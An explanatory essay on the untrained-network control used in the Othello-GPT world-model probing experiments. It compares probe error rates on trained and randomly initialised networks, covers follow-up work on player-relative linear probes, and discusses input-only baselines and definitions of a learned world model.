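# The untrained-network control in the Othello-GPT probing experiments

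## Othello-GPT, probes and the question of who computes the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the board position from the numbers the model computes internally. At best, the probes got 1.7% of the tiles wrong. But because the probes were themselves trained, they might have learned to work out the position on their own. To test this, the group used an untrained-network control. They ran the probes on a copy of the network with random weights, which had learned nothing about Othello, and the probes got about a quarter of the tiles wrong.

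The experiment belongs to a dispute about what a network learns when it is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. One view is that it learns surface statistics, a long list of correlations between items with no model of the process that produced them. The other is that it develops a world model, an internal representation of that process. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can fully describe the process that produces it. A board game has a small world with exact rules, so a researcher can say what a world model of it would have to contain. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) calls the Othello version of the second view the Othello World Model Hypothesis, which holds that language models trained on Othello moves can acquire a relevant world model, including the board layout.

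Kenneth Li illustrated the problem with a parable in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow sits outside a window and hears two players call out their moves. It never sees the board, yet after many games it starts to call out moves, nearly all of them legal. An observer could not tell from the calls alone how the crow does this. Finding birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position, would be much better evidence. Li compared finding accurate probes to finding the seeds.

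### Why a disc's colour is hard to compute

Two players play Othello on an 8 by 8 board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour, with matching colours diagonally opposite. Black moves first. Each move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means trapping a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the outflanked discs. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

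A two-move opening from the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* shows what this does to a tile. Letters name the columns and numbers the rows. White begins on D4 and E5, Black on E4 and D5. Black plays C4, which traps the white disc on D4 between C4 and E4, and D4 turns black. White answers with C3. Now D4 lies on the diagonal between two white discs, C3 and E5, so it turns white again. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, and the record of the game reads "C4, C3". D4 is not in it. (Othello-GPT's games start from the mirror image of this layout, with C5, D6, E3 and F4 as the possible first moves. Nothing in the argument depends on the difference.)

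It is easy to tell from a list of moves whether a tile is occupied. The four centre tiles always are, and any other tile is occupied exactly when it appears in the list. As Li and colleagues note, occupancy is a linear function of the input, since it is a sum in which each move counts independently of the others.

Working out a disc's colour takes more than such a tally. The first step is to identify who placed the disc, which mostly follows from whether the move came at an odd or even place in the list, though passes disrupt this pattern and the list does not mark them. The next is to check whether each later move flipped the disc. That depends on the colours of the other discs in the row at that moment, which depend on earlier flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested a classifier that was given which tiles had received a disc, from whom and how long ago, but no simulation of flips.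 It got 80% of all tiles right, but that figure is inflated by empty tiles, which are easy to classify. On occupied tiles alone it got 64%, where guessing randomly between black and white would get half.

### The network and its games

Othello-GPT is a small GPT, the type of network behind most current language models. It has 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc, which excludes the four centre tiles. The tokens are only labels. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 and B4 are neighbours on the board, so the network has to learn any board geometry it uses from the games.

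The network first turns each move into a vector of 512 numbers. Eight layers then process these vectors in order, each combining a move's vector only with those of earlier moves. Each layer outputs a vector of 512 numbers for every move, and these vectors are the network's activations. A final linear step uses the last layer's vector for the latest move to score each of the 60 tiles as the next move. Training adjusts the weights to give the move actually played a higher probability. The network is never given the board state, either as input or as a training target.

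Li and colleagues trained the network separately on two sets of games. The "championship" set contains about 140,000 games from two online archives (7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other), played by people trying to win. They used a random 80% of these for training. The "synthetic" set has 20 million training games made of random legal moves, and almost 3.8 million more for validation.

The researchers had each network predict the next move at every step of the validation games and checked whether its top choice was legal. The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The championship network, which was trained on far fewer games, did so 5.17% of the time. An untrained Othello-GPT, with random starting weights, did so 93.29% of the time.

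Garg later ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found 34 illegal moves in 58,992 positions. The rate was higher right after a pass, at about 1.3%, but that is still low for the one situation in which the list of moves is misleading about whose turn it is.

To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues built another training set of 20 million games from which they removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the rest still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never encountered. This rules out memorisation of whole games, but the network might still have relied on surface statistics, since a large enough set of partial regularities might also yield legal moves. The researchers therefore turned from the network's output to its activations.

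### What a probe is

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Here, each of the 64 tiles has its own probe, which predicts whether the tile is black, white or empty. The researcher feeds the network a partial game, records the activation vector *x* at a chosen layer after the latest move, and pairs it with the tile's true state, which an ordinary Othello program supplies. After collecting pairs from many games, the researcher trains the probe on 80% of them, keeping the network's own weights frozen, and measures its error rate on the remaining 20%.

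Li and colleagues used two kinds. The linear probe is

softmax(*Wx*)

where *x* is the vector of 512 activations and *W* is a matrix of weights that the probe learns. Multiplying them gives three scores, one for each possible state of the tile. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. The probe's answer is the state with the highest probability.

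The nonlinear probe adds one step in the middle:

softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

Here the matrix *W*₂ acts first and turns the 512 activations into *H* intermediate numbers, called hidden units. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and the matrix *W*₁ computes the three scores from the resulting numbers. Training sets both matrices, and the researcher chooses *H*.

That middle step lets a probe respond to combinations of activations. In a linear probe, each activation changes a score by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other activations are. A hidden unit with ReLU can stay at zero until several activations together push it above zero. Flips depend on combinations, because a disc turns when there is an opposing disc at each end of its row. A nonlinear probe therefore has at least some of the means to compute flips itself.

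### The probe as a suspect

Researchers keep probes simple for this reason. Li explains in The Gradient that a classifier of limited capacity does better the more informative its input is, so a high score should indicate an informative input. But Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that when a probe scores well, either the representation encodes the property or the probe has just learned the task. They point out that when a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task from it.

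They demonstrated the danger by training probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to label words with their parts of speech, then repeating the training with a label drawn at random for each word in the vocabulary. ELMo could not have encoded the random labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at learning labels that were not in the representation.

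Othello is an awkward case for this doubt because the moves determine the board completely. Any activations that preserve the list of moves also contain, in a sense, the full position, which a short program could extract. The presence of board information in the activations therefore doesn't settle whether the network or the probe computes the board. The network may have already worked out which discs flip, leaving a result that the probe only has to read off. Or the activations may hold little more than the moves, and the probe, trained on the correct boards for a very large number of positions, may be working out the flips.

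Probing an untrained copy of the network can show whether the probe works out the board itself or reads it from the activations. The copy differs from the trained network only in that its weights were never trained to predict Othello moves. It also has eight layers and 512 numbers per vector, it receives the same moves, and its probe has the same form and trains on the same correct answers. If the probe works out the board from traces of the moves, it should do about as well on the copy as on the trained network, provided that the random weights leave those traces in usable form. If it relies on a board that training has put into the activations, it should do much worse on the copy.

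The comparison predates 2022. Li's essay in The Gradient says that earlier studies of language models, on colour, direction and the tracking of simple states, had compared trained models with randomly initialised ones. This is true of the state-tracking study, by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021). *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* gave two language models, BART and T5, short texts in which things change, such as instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and used linear probes to try to recover the final state of each object. It included a randomly initialised network to check that the probes' success came from the models' representations and not from the text itself. On the beakers, probes got about 75% of objects entirely right with the trained models and 64.9% with the random one. On transcripts of a text adventure game, the figures were 95%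 to 97% and 74.5%. The random network did scarcely better than assuming that nothing had changed since the start, which scored 62.7% on the beakers and 74.1% on the game.

In the colour study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) did not use an untrained network as a baseline, so the essay's account is too broad. They compared their language models with word co-occurrence counts and with fastText, a set of simpler word vectors, and shuffled the colour codes as a further control.

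The practice is older than any of these studies. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers on randomly initialised recurrent networks. They traced the method to reservoir computing, in which a random network stays fixed and only the classifier that reads it is trained. They also cite Conneau and colleagues, who had used untrained networks as a baseline for sentence representations and found that these beat many trained ones on several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains. Random weights can therefore preserve the input rather well. Li and colleagues were not surprised that probes on their own random network beat a constant guess, since some information about the moves should survive, and they treated the gap between the random and the trained network as the important comparison.

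## Probing an untrained network: design, results and repeats

Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to three networks: an untrained Othello-GPT as the control, one trained on the championship games and one trained on the synthetic games. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on the activations after each of the eight layers. The random 80:20 split divides pairs of activations and tile states rather than whole games, so positions from a single game can fall on both sides of the split. This may make the probes look slightly more accurate than they are, but it applies to all three networks.

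### Error rates by layer

The table gives the percentage of tile states that each probe got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
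| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

With linear probes, training lowers the error rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Li and colleagues called the improvement marginal and concluded that any representation of the board in the network was not a simple linear one. Later work overturned that conclusion by changing the labels from black and white to the player-relative "mine" and "yours". With nonlinear probes, training makes a much larger difference. The untrained network's error rate stays at about 26% across the layers, while the championship network's falls as low as 9.4% and the synthetic network's as low as 1.7%.

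At layer 7, where probes do best on the network trained on synthetic games, giving the probe a hidden layer cuts its error rate from 22.2% to 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same change cuts the error rate only from 28.7% to 26.2%. On a board of 64 tiles, that is a drop from about 14 wrong tiles to 1 for the trained network, and from about 18 to 17 for the untrained one. If the hidden layer were working out the flips for itself, it should have helped more on the untrained network, as long as the probe could read the moves there.

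In the untrained network, the error generally rises slightly with depth, as the activations pass through more random layers. In the synthetic network, the nonlinear probe's error rate falls at every step from layer 1 to layer 7, then rises at layer 8, whose output the network uses to score the next move. A steady fall is expected if successive layers compute the board state, but it could also occur if they only gather the moves into a form that suits the probe. The trend therefore supports the first explanation but does not prove it.

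### What random weights preserve

An error rate of 26% is still much better than that of the constant guess, which answers "empty" for every tile. Li and colleagues give two conflicting figures for this guess. They put it at 52.95% in the main text, right after stating that they report error rates, but give an error rate of 47% in a footnote. The two figures add up to about 100%, so one must be the error rate and the other the accuracy.

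The footnote reverses the error rate and the accuracy of answering "empty" for every tile. An Othello board starts with 4 discs, every move adds one, and a full game ends with 64, so the average position holds about 34. Random games do run to nearly full length. The 1,000 that Garg generated contained 58,992 positions, or about 59 per game. Answering "empty" is therefore wrong for about 34 of the 64 tiles, or 53%, and right for the other 47%.

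By the same count, a probe that identified every occupied tile but guessed each disc's colour at random would have an error rate of about 26.5%, because it would get every empty tile right and half of the occupied ones wrong. (Starting from the footnote's 47% would give 23.5%, which is lower than the error rate of any probe on the untrained network.) The nonlinear probes on the untrained network had error rates between 25.4% and 26.4%, and the linear ones were slightly above 26.5%. Because these rates combine occupancy and colour, the probes may have made some mistakes about occupancy and offset them by predicting colour slightly better than chance. Either way, they could have got these scores without any information about flips.

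Random weights could preserve this much because each move enters the network as its own random vector of 512 numbers. Random vectors of that length are nearly at right angles to one another, so a probe can still tell them apart after the network has added them together. An untrained layer mixes the moves made so far roughly evenly, because it has not learned to favour any of them. A probe can then detect whether the vector for C4 is in the mixture, and so whether C4 is occupied. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that some information about the board survives in "random projections of game move tokens". But an even mixture keeps much less of the order of the moves, and the order determines who placed each disc. This would explain why the error rates are so close to the coin-toss figure.

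The comparison between the trained and untrained networks also has a weakness, because part of the gap may come from training having made the moves easier to read. Garg's classifier, which had the owner and age of each disc but did not simulate flips, got 20% of tiles wrong. The probes on the untrained network did worse, so they failed to recover even some of the simple facts in the list of moves.

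Li and colleagues compared the probes' weights as well as their scores. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space for each tile, and for the nonlinear probes the researchers used the second layer's weights. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most, and drew lines between neighbouring tiles. The board's grid was somewhat clearer in the plots for the trained networks than in those for the untrained network, where it was jumbled but not a random scatter.

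Some of that geometry may come from the labels. Neighbouring tiles often change together in real games, and a probe trained on real boards can pick up those correlations whichever network's activations it uses. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect these correlations. Since they judged the plots by eye, the geometry adds little evidence beyond the error rates.

### The 100 reruns

To rule out chance, Li and colleagues ran the probing experiment 100 times with different random seeds. The standard deviations of the error rates ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the gap of 24.5 points at layer 7.

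The researchers do not say what the seeds changed across their 100 runs. A seed can determine the probe's starting weights, the split of the data or the weights of the untrained network itself. If the seeds affected only the probes and the data, all 100 runs used the same random network, and the small spread does not show how much the results would vary with a different one. The README for the group's code, *Othello World* by likenneth, does not make this clear. The seeds probably did not change the trained networks' weights, because that would have meant training each network 100 times, with eight GPUs in the default setup. Drawing new weights for the untrained network takes very little computation, but whether the researchers did so is unclear.

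### Repeats in Othello and chess

The best-known follow-up reports a much lower baseline for an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the released synthetic network and on a randomly initialised one, and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. The probes on the random network were right on 33.9% to 37% of tiles, depending on the layer, compared with 71.1% to 73.3% for Li and colleagues' linear probes on their own random network.

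The rest of the follow-up's results are much closer to the original's. For layers 1 to 7 of the trained network, the nonlinear probes' accuracies are within about a percentage point of the original's, and those of the linear probes for black, white and empty are 3 to 5 points lower. The untrained baseline is the only result that differs greatly. Its accuracy is below even the 47% of the constant guess, and close to the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three states at random.

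Nanda and colleagues do not explain this. They describe the baseline only as a linear probe trained on a randomly initialised GPT, and the README for their code, *mech int othelloGPT*, does not mention it. Player-relative labels cannot be the reason, because "empty" means the same thing under both sets of labels, and a properly trained probe should at least learn to give the most common answer. A probe would score near one third if its answers were unrelated to the activations. That could happen, for example, if a probe trained on one network were applied to another, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

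Whatever the cause, the figure is not a credible measure of what random weights preserve, and using it would greatly exaggerate the effect of training. A better reference point is the same paper's baseline that uses no network, which picks the most common state for each tile at each point in the game and is right 61.8% of the time.

A repeat in chess gives a more plausible result. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained GPTs with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games, written as strings of characters. Linear probes then classified each square as blank or as one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, making 13 classes in all. Karvonen used player-relative labels, trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000.

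The best probes on the trained networks classified 99.1% of squares correctly with 8 layers and 99.6% with 16, compared with 75.0% and 74.7% on untrained networks of the same sizes. As in Othello, the untrained scores are less impressive than they look, because a chess game starts with 32 pieces and never gains any, so at least half the squares are always blank. Karvonen also reports F1 scores, which combine how many of a probe's identifications are correct with how many of the true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every class scored above 0.97 with the trained networks, while the untrained networks gave about 0.82 for blank squares and between 0.47 and 0.68 for the pieces.

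An earlier write-up, Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls the random network a "sanity check" and gives its accuracy as 70.8% and 70.6%. From that version to the later one, the untrained baseline rose by about 4 points and the trained score by only about 1. The untrained baseline evidently depends on the details of the probing, so a difference of a few points between two studies means little. Variation of that size does not explain the 34% in the Othello follow-up, which is nearly 40 points away from Li and colleagues' figure.

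The chess work also shows why the control is worth running. Karvonen trained a probe to estimate the Elo rating, a standard measure of skill, of the player with the white pieces. Its average error of 150 points looked less impressive once a probe on an untrained network had an average error of 215. Most of the players had ratings within a narrow range, so even a poor probe could not be far off. Karvonen then switched to telling players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. This separated the networks better, with about 70% accuracy for the untrained ones and 89% to 90% for the trained ones. The skill probes on the untrained networks did better at deeper layers, so random layers do not always make a property harder to read. Karvonen has no explanation for this.

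### When training makes no difference

In some settings the untrained network does as well as the trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) gives a clear example from SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. Training had rewarded it for molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which combines several chemical properties. The researchers fed 32,054 molecules to the trained network and to an untrained one with the same architecture, and trained linear probes to predict eleven properties from the activations.

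For drug-likeness, the probes reached an R² of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. R² is the share of the variation in a property that the predictions account for. The two networks' scores differed by no more than 0.036 on any property, and the untrained network scored slightly higher for molecular size. Training did have an effect, since only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules, but the probes were recovering properties that the network's input and architecture made available before training.

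Without the untrained network, the researchers could easily have missed this. They had also trained probes on shuffled labels, and those performed no better than chance, so memorisation was not the problem. But a shuffled-label test cannot show whether a property was already easy to read from the input. Molecular size was easy to read, and the probes predicted it with an R² of 0.996. Occupancy in Othello is similar because it follows directly from the list of moves, but disc colour does not. The trained and untrained Othello networks must differ most on colour, since perfect knowledge of occupancy alone leaves an error rate of 26.5%.

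A S and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one random initialisation, so the variation they report comes from the probes and not from the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a remedy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using a standard analysis, found apparent responses in its brain. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with many random versions of itself, so that a researcher can see the range of scores that random weights produce. The comparison yields a *p*-value:

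*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

Here *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number of them that score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. With 20, it is 1/21, which is still below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each. In the first, linear probes on the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none performed statistically differently from probes on the random networks. In the second, the probes labelled words with their parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual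 words and survives a pass through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using pythia-160m. This time the random versions kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them had random weights. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. In the trained model, R² rose slightly across the layers, and the final layers did clearly better than those of the random versions.

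In all three tasks, a simple probe can get much of the answer from the words themselves. The paper notes that a target that cannot be linearly decoded from the input would make a useful contrast. Disc colour in Othello is one such target. Running the test on Othello-GPT would mean probing perhaps 100 untrained networks, each with newly drawn weights. Given the 24.5-point gap at layer 7, it would be surprising if any of them came close to the trained network.

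A more informative control, modelled on the place-name experiment, would keep the trained vectors for the 60 moves and randomise only the eight layers. Li and colleagues randomised the move vectors too, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from better move vectors and how much from what the layers do with them.

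## Other probing evidence: how much of the work the probe does

The argument from the untrained network has two steps, and the first is much safer than the second. The first step is to attribute the gap in the nonlinear probe's error rates to training. At layer 7, the error rate is 26.2% for the untrained network and 1.7% for the trained one. Training almost certainly caused this gap, because the kind of probe, the architecture and the moves are the same for both networks, and only the weights differ.

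The second step, from "training made the board easier to recover" to "the trained network has worked out the board", needs further evidence, because training could raise a probe's accuracy without the network computing any flips.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models, which include GPTs, map different inputs to different activations, both with random weights and during training. It also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations. Since the moves determine the board, the activations of both the trained and untrained Othello networks in principle determine it too. The control therefore measures how easily a small probe with limited training data can extract the board, not whether the activations contain the information.

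### A compressed list of moves

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the 2022 paper did not impress her, because the probe itself might have computed the board state. Even if Othello-GPT's activations were only a compressed copy of the moves and did not encode the board, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could learn to decode the moves and work out the state of a tile from them.

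Mitchell does not discuss the untrained-network control, which answers much of the objection. The untrained network's activations are a compressed copy of the moves in this sense, yet the nonlinear probe failed on them. So the probe cannot decode just any compressed list of moves and then play through the game.

Training could lead the network to store the moves in a more convenient form, with the owner and age of every disc easy to read, and the probe might then work out the flips itself. The error rates would still show the same large gap between the trained and untrained networks. Li and colleagues found higher accuracy with more hidden units, but this doesn't settle the question, because a larger probe should do better whether it is reading a board or computing one. The explanation is unlikely because the probe would have to work out a whole game's flips with a single hidden layer, but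 the control does not exclude it.

Neel Nanda, the first author of the 2023 follow-up, had reached a similar verdict in an earlier blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023). The probes failed on the random-network control and worked better at some layers than at others, which Nanda took as signs that they had found something real in the trained network. He still called them "suggestive, but far from conclusive" evidence, for much the same reason as Mitchell. He gave more weight to Li and colleagues' interventions, which changed the activations and altered the predicted moves.

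### Mine and yours

The contrast between linear and nonlinear probes also puzzled Nanda. He expected any feature a network had already computed to be a direction in activation space, where a linear probe can read it, but Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed. Either the network represented the board in some essentially nonlinear way, or it represented something simpler linearly and the nonlinear probe computed the board from that. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted the second in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper and expected the first.

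Nanda found the answer while looking at individual neurons. Some were active on every other move. One in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on one tile and a black disc on the next tile diagonally, but on alternate moves it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. For the player to move, both patterns are an opposing disc followed by one of the player's own. Nanda then trained linear probes only on positions with one player to move, and they were almost perfectly accurate. They also worked reasonably well on the other player's positions once he reversed their outputs.

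So the network represents whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", and the disc's colour can be worked out from that and whose turn it is. The table gives the four cases, with each fact also written as a number.

| To move | Disc, for that player | *a* | *b* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | −1 | −1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | +1 | +1 | black |

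The disc is white exactly when *a* and *b* differ. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR, and no linear probe can compute it from the two facts. The amount by which such a probe scores white above black has the form

*c* + *ua* + *vb*

where *c*, *u* and *v* are fixed numbers. To be right every time, the probe needs a positive result in the two white rows and a negative one in the two black rows. But the two white rows add up to 2*c*, and so do the two black rows. One total cannot be both positive and negative.

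A hidden layer removes the obstacle. The sum ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) equals 2 in both white rows and 0 in both black ones. Two more hidden units, ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(−*a* − *b*), sum to 2 in the black rows and 0 in the white ones, so four units per tile are enough to turn "mine or yours" into a colour.

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes with the new labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" on the network that Li and colleagues had released, and the probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75.0%. Knowing exactly which tiles were full and guessing each disc's colour at random would give about 73.5%, so the colour probes detected little more than which tiles were full.

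Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) independently found the same thing in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, with accuracies rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. Their eight figures also help to explain an oddity in the follow-up, which lists 90.9% for the move vectors before any layer has processed them. Such a vector contains only the latest move, so a probe could not recover most of the board from it. Since the two series are almost identical, the follow-up's probably begins after the first layer.

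### What the hidden layer was doing

Nanda conjectured that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had extracted whose turn it was and whether the disc was "mine", then computed their XOR. If so, both sides of the dispute were partly right. The probe did some of the computation, but only a small final step, using a representation that the network had learned.

The control could not have revealed this. On the untrained network, the probe has no usable "mine or yours" signal to convert, so it fails there whether or not it performs the conversion on the trained network. Its failure shows that the probe cannot do the whole job alone, but it could still be doing part of it.

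Garg's reanalysis of the released network offers some support for the conjecture. Garg trained every probe on about 4,700 positions per tile, far fewer than in the original work. With colour labels, the nonlinear probe reached 89.2%. With player-relative labels, a linear probe reached 98.6%, and adding a hidden layer brought no improvement (98.5%). One would expect these results if the hidden layer had mainly served to convert the labels, a step it has to learn from examples.

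Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a smaller probe for the board state. It learns one vector per tile, one per state, and a shared map from the activations. This takes 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary set of linear probes (64 tiles × 3 states × 512 activations), and the probe still reaches 99% accuracy. Because the ordinary probes gain nothing from their extra weights, their accuracy probably doesn't come from spare capacity.

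A test of whether the network holds a second copy of the board is harder to interpret. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports linear probes that reached 99.4% accuracy at layer 5. When the directions those probes used were deleted and new probes were trained on what remained, accuracy fell to 33%, and the paper concludes that the representation is unique. But 33% is well below the 47% that the constant guess scores. This suggests a problem with the retraining or the scoring, so the drop is weaker evidence of uniqueness than it appears.

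The linear probes changed Mitchell's mind. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she points out that a linear probe is not powerful enough to turn a list of moves into a board, and calls herself "quite impressed" by the follow-up, all the more because she and some collaborators had tried to disprove its claims and failed. She accepts that the board representation affects the network's predictions, but thinks no one has yet shown that it is abstract and efficient to use, particularly since later work suggested that the network computes it from many local rules.

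In their recent textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) present the evidence in the same order. They raise the possibility that the nonlinear probe computed the board, then credit the linear probes with settling the question. Like Mitchell, they don't mention the untrained network. The omission is understandable because the linear result is stronger on this point, but the untrained-network control had already made the simplest form of the objection untenable in 2022.

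### Predicting the board without the network

A linear probe's accuracy can still overstate what the network has computed if simple facts about the moves already predict most of the board. The untrained network would be the natural check, but Li and colleagues probed theirs only for colour, and the accuracies of 34% to 37% in the follow-up are too low to be credible. Garg used an input-only baseline, which needs no network. This method trains classifiers to predict the board from a chosen set of simple facts about the moves and treats the best result as a floor. Only accuracy above that floor is evidence that the network has computed something more.

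Garg built three floors for Othello, each adding to the one before:

- O1 uses only the tile's position and the number of the move.
- O2 adds whether the tile was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it lies from the latest move.
- O3 adds whether anyone has ever played on the tile, which player did so and how many moves ago.

O3 amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so what remains above it is the effect of the flips. Garg calls the distance between the floor and a perfect score the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

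(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The ceiling here is exactly 100% because the moves determine the board. If the floor is 80%, a probe that scores 90% recovers half the headroom between the floor and the ceiling. A probe that scores below the floor gets a negative share.

The data came from eight random positions in each of 1,000 new games. Garg put all positions from the same game in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the overlap between sets in Li and colleagues' random split. The table shows how much of the headroom the probes recovered.

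| Floor | Floor accuracy, colour | Nonlinear probe, colour | Linear probe, colour | Floor accuracy, player-relative | Linear probe, player-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 62% | 72% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| O2 | 66% | 68% | 24% | 66% | 96% |
| O3 | 80% | 45% | −30% | 81% | 92% |

The linear colour probe's accuracy of about 75% is no evidence that the network represents the board, because a classifier that knows who placed each disc and ignores flips does better. The linear player-relative probe closes 92% of the gap to perfect accuracy, even with O3 as the baseline. A linear probe cannot simulate the flips, so the network must have done most of that computation.

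The 45% for the nonlinear colour probe is less reliable because Garg's probes had so little training data. Li and colleagues' own probe at layer 7 was right on 98.3% of tiles. Against the same 80% floor, that is roughly 91% of the headroom, about as much as the linear player-relative probe recovers.

Garg also tested how much the activations improve a linear probe that already has the facts in O3. Adding them left accuracy on colour essentially unchanged (76.8% to 76.7%) but raised accuracy on player-relative labels from 80.8% to 98.9%. This test is fairer to the network than a direct comparison with the floor, because it does not penalise the activations for discarding facts that the floor uses.

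Garg notes that a floor which approximated the flips would be higher than these. The features appear to describe only the tile in question and its distance from the latest move, not the discs around it, and no classifier could work out flips from that. The 80% therefore does not show what a nonlinear probe could achieve with a well-organised list of all the moves, which matters for Mitchell's original objection. Training Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe on such a list, with the owner and age of every disc on the board, would test the objection directly.

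### When a representation counts as learned

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three members of the Harvard group, later made this kind of check part of a definition in their paper *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* The definition starts with a world that produces data. Here the world is the Othello board and the data is the list of moves. A network turns the data into activations, which contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps them to a simplified description of the world. The function has to be simple for the same reason that probes do.

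The definition covers only the current state of the world and deliberately leaves out whether the network can simulate the effects of actions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, think that decoding states reveals little about how a network captures the structure of its data. They cite a finding that an Othello network trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. They infer that a network can make legal moves almost perfectly, and a probe can decode the board from it almost perfectly, while the network probably relies on memorised statistics. Li and colleagues' championship network does not fit that description well, since it made illegal moves 5.17% of the time and its best probe got 9.4% of tiles wrong. Still, an accurate readout of the board is not evidence that the network applies the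 rules consistently.

Even for states, the basic definition includes trivial cases, because the model may already be easy to read from the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. For a linear probe, this means that no linear function of the moves can give the same description. Occupancy in Othello fails this condition because it is a linear function of the moves. The full player-relative board appears to meet it, because the linear probes far exceed Garg's floors. A separate condition excludes models that are just as easy to read from the network's output, because the task itself would have forced the network to represent them.

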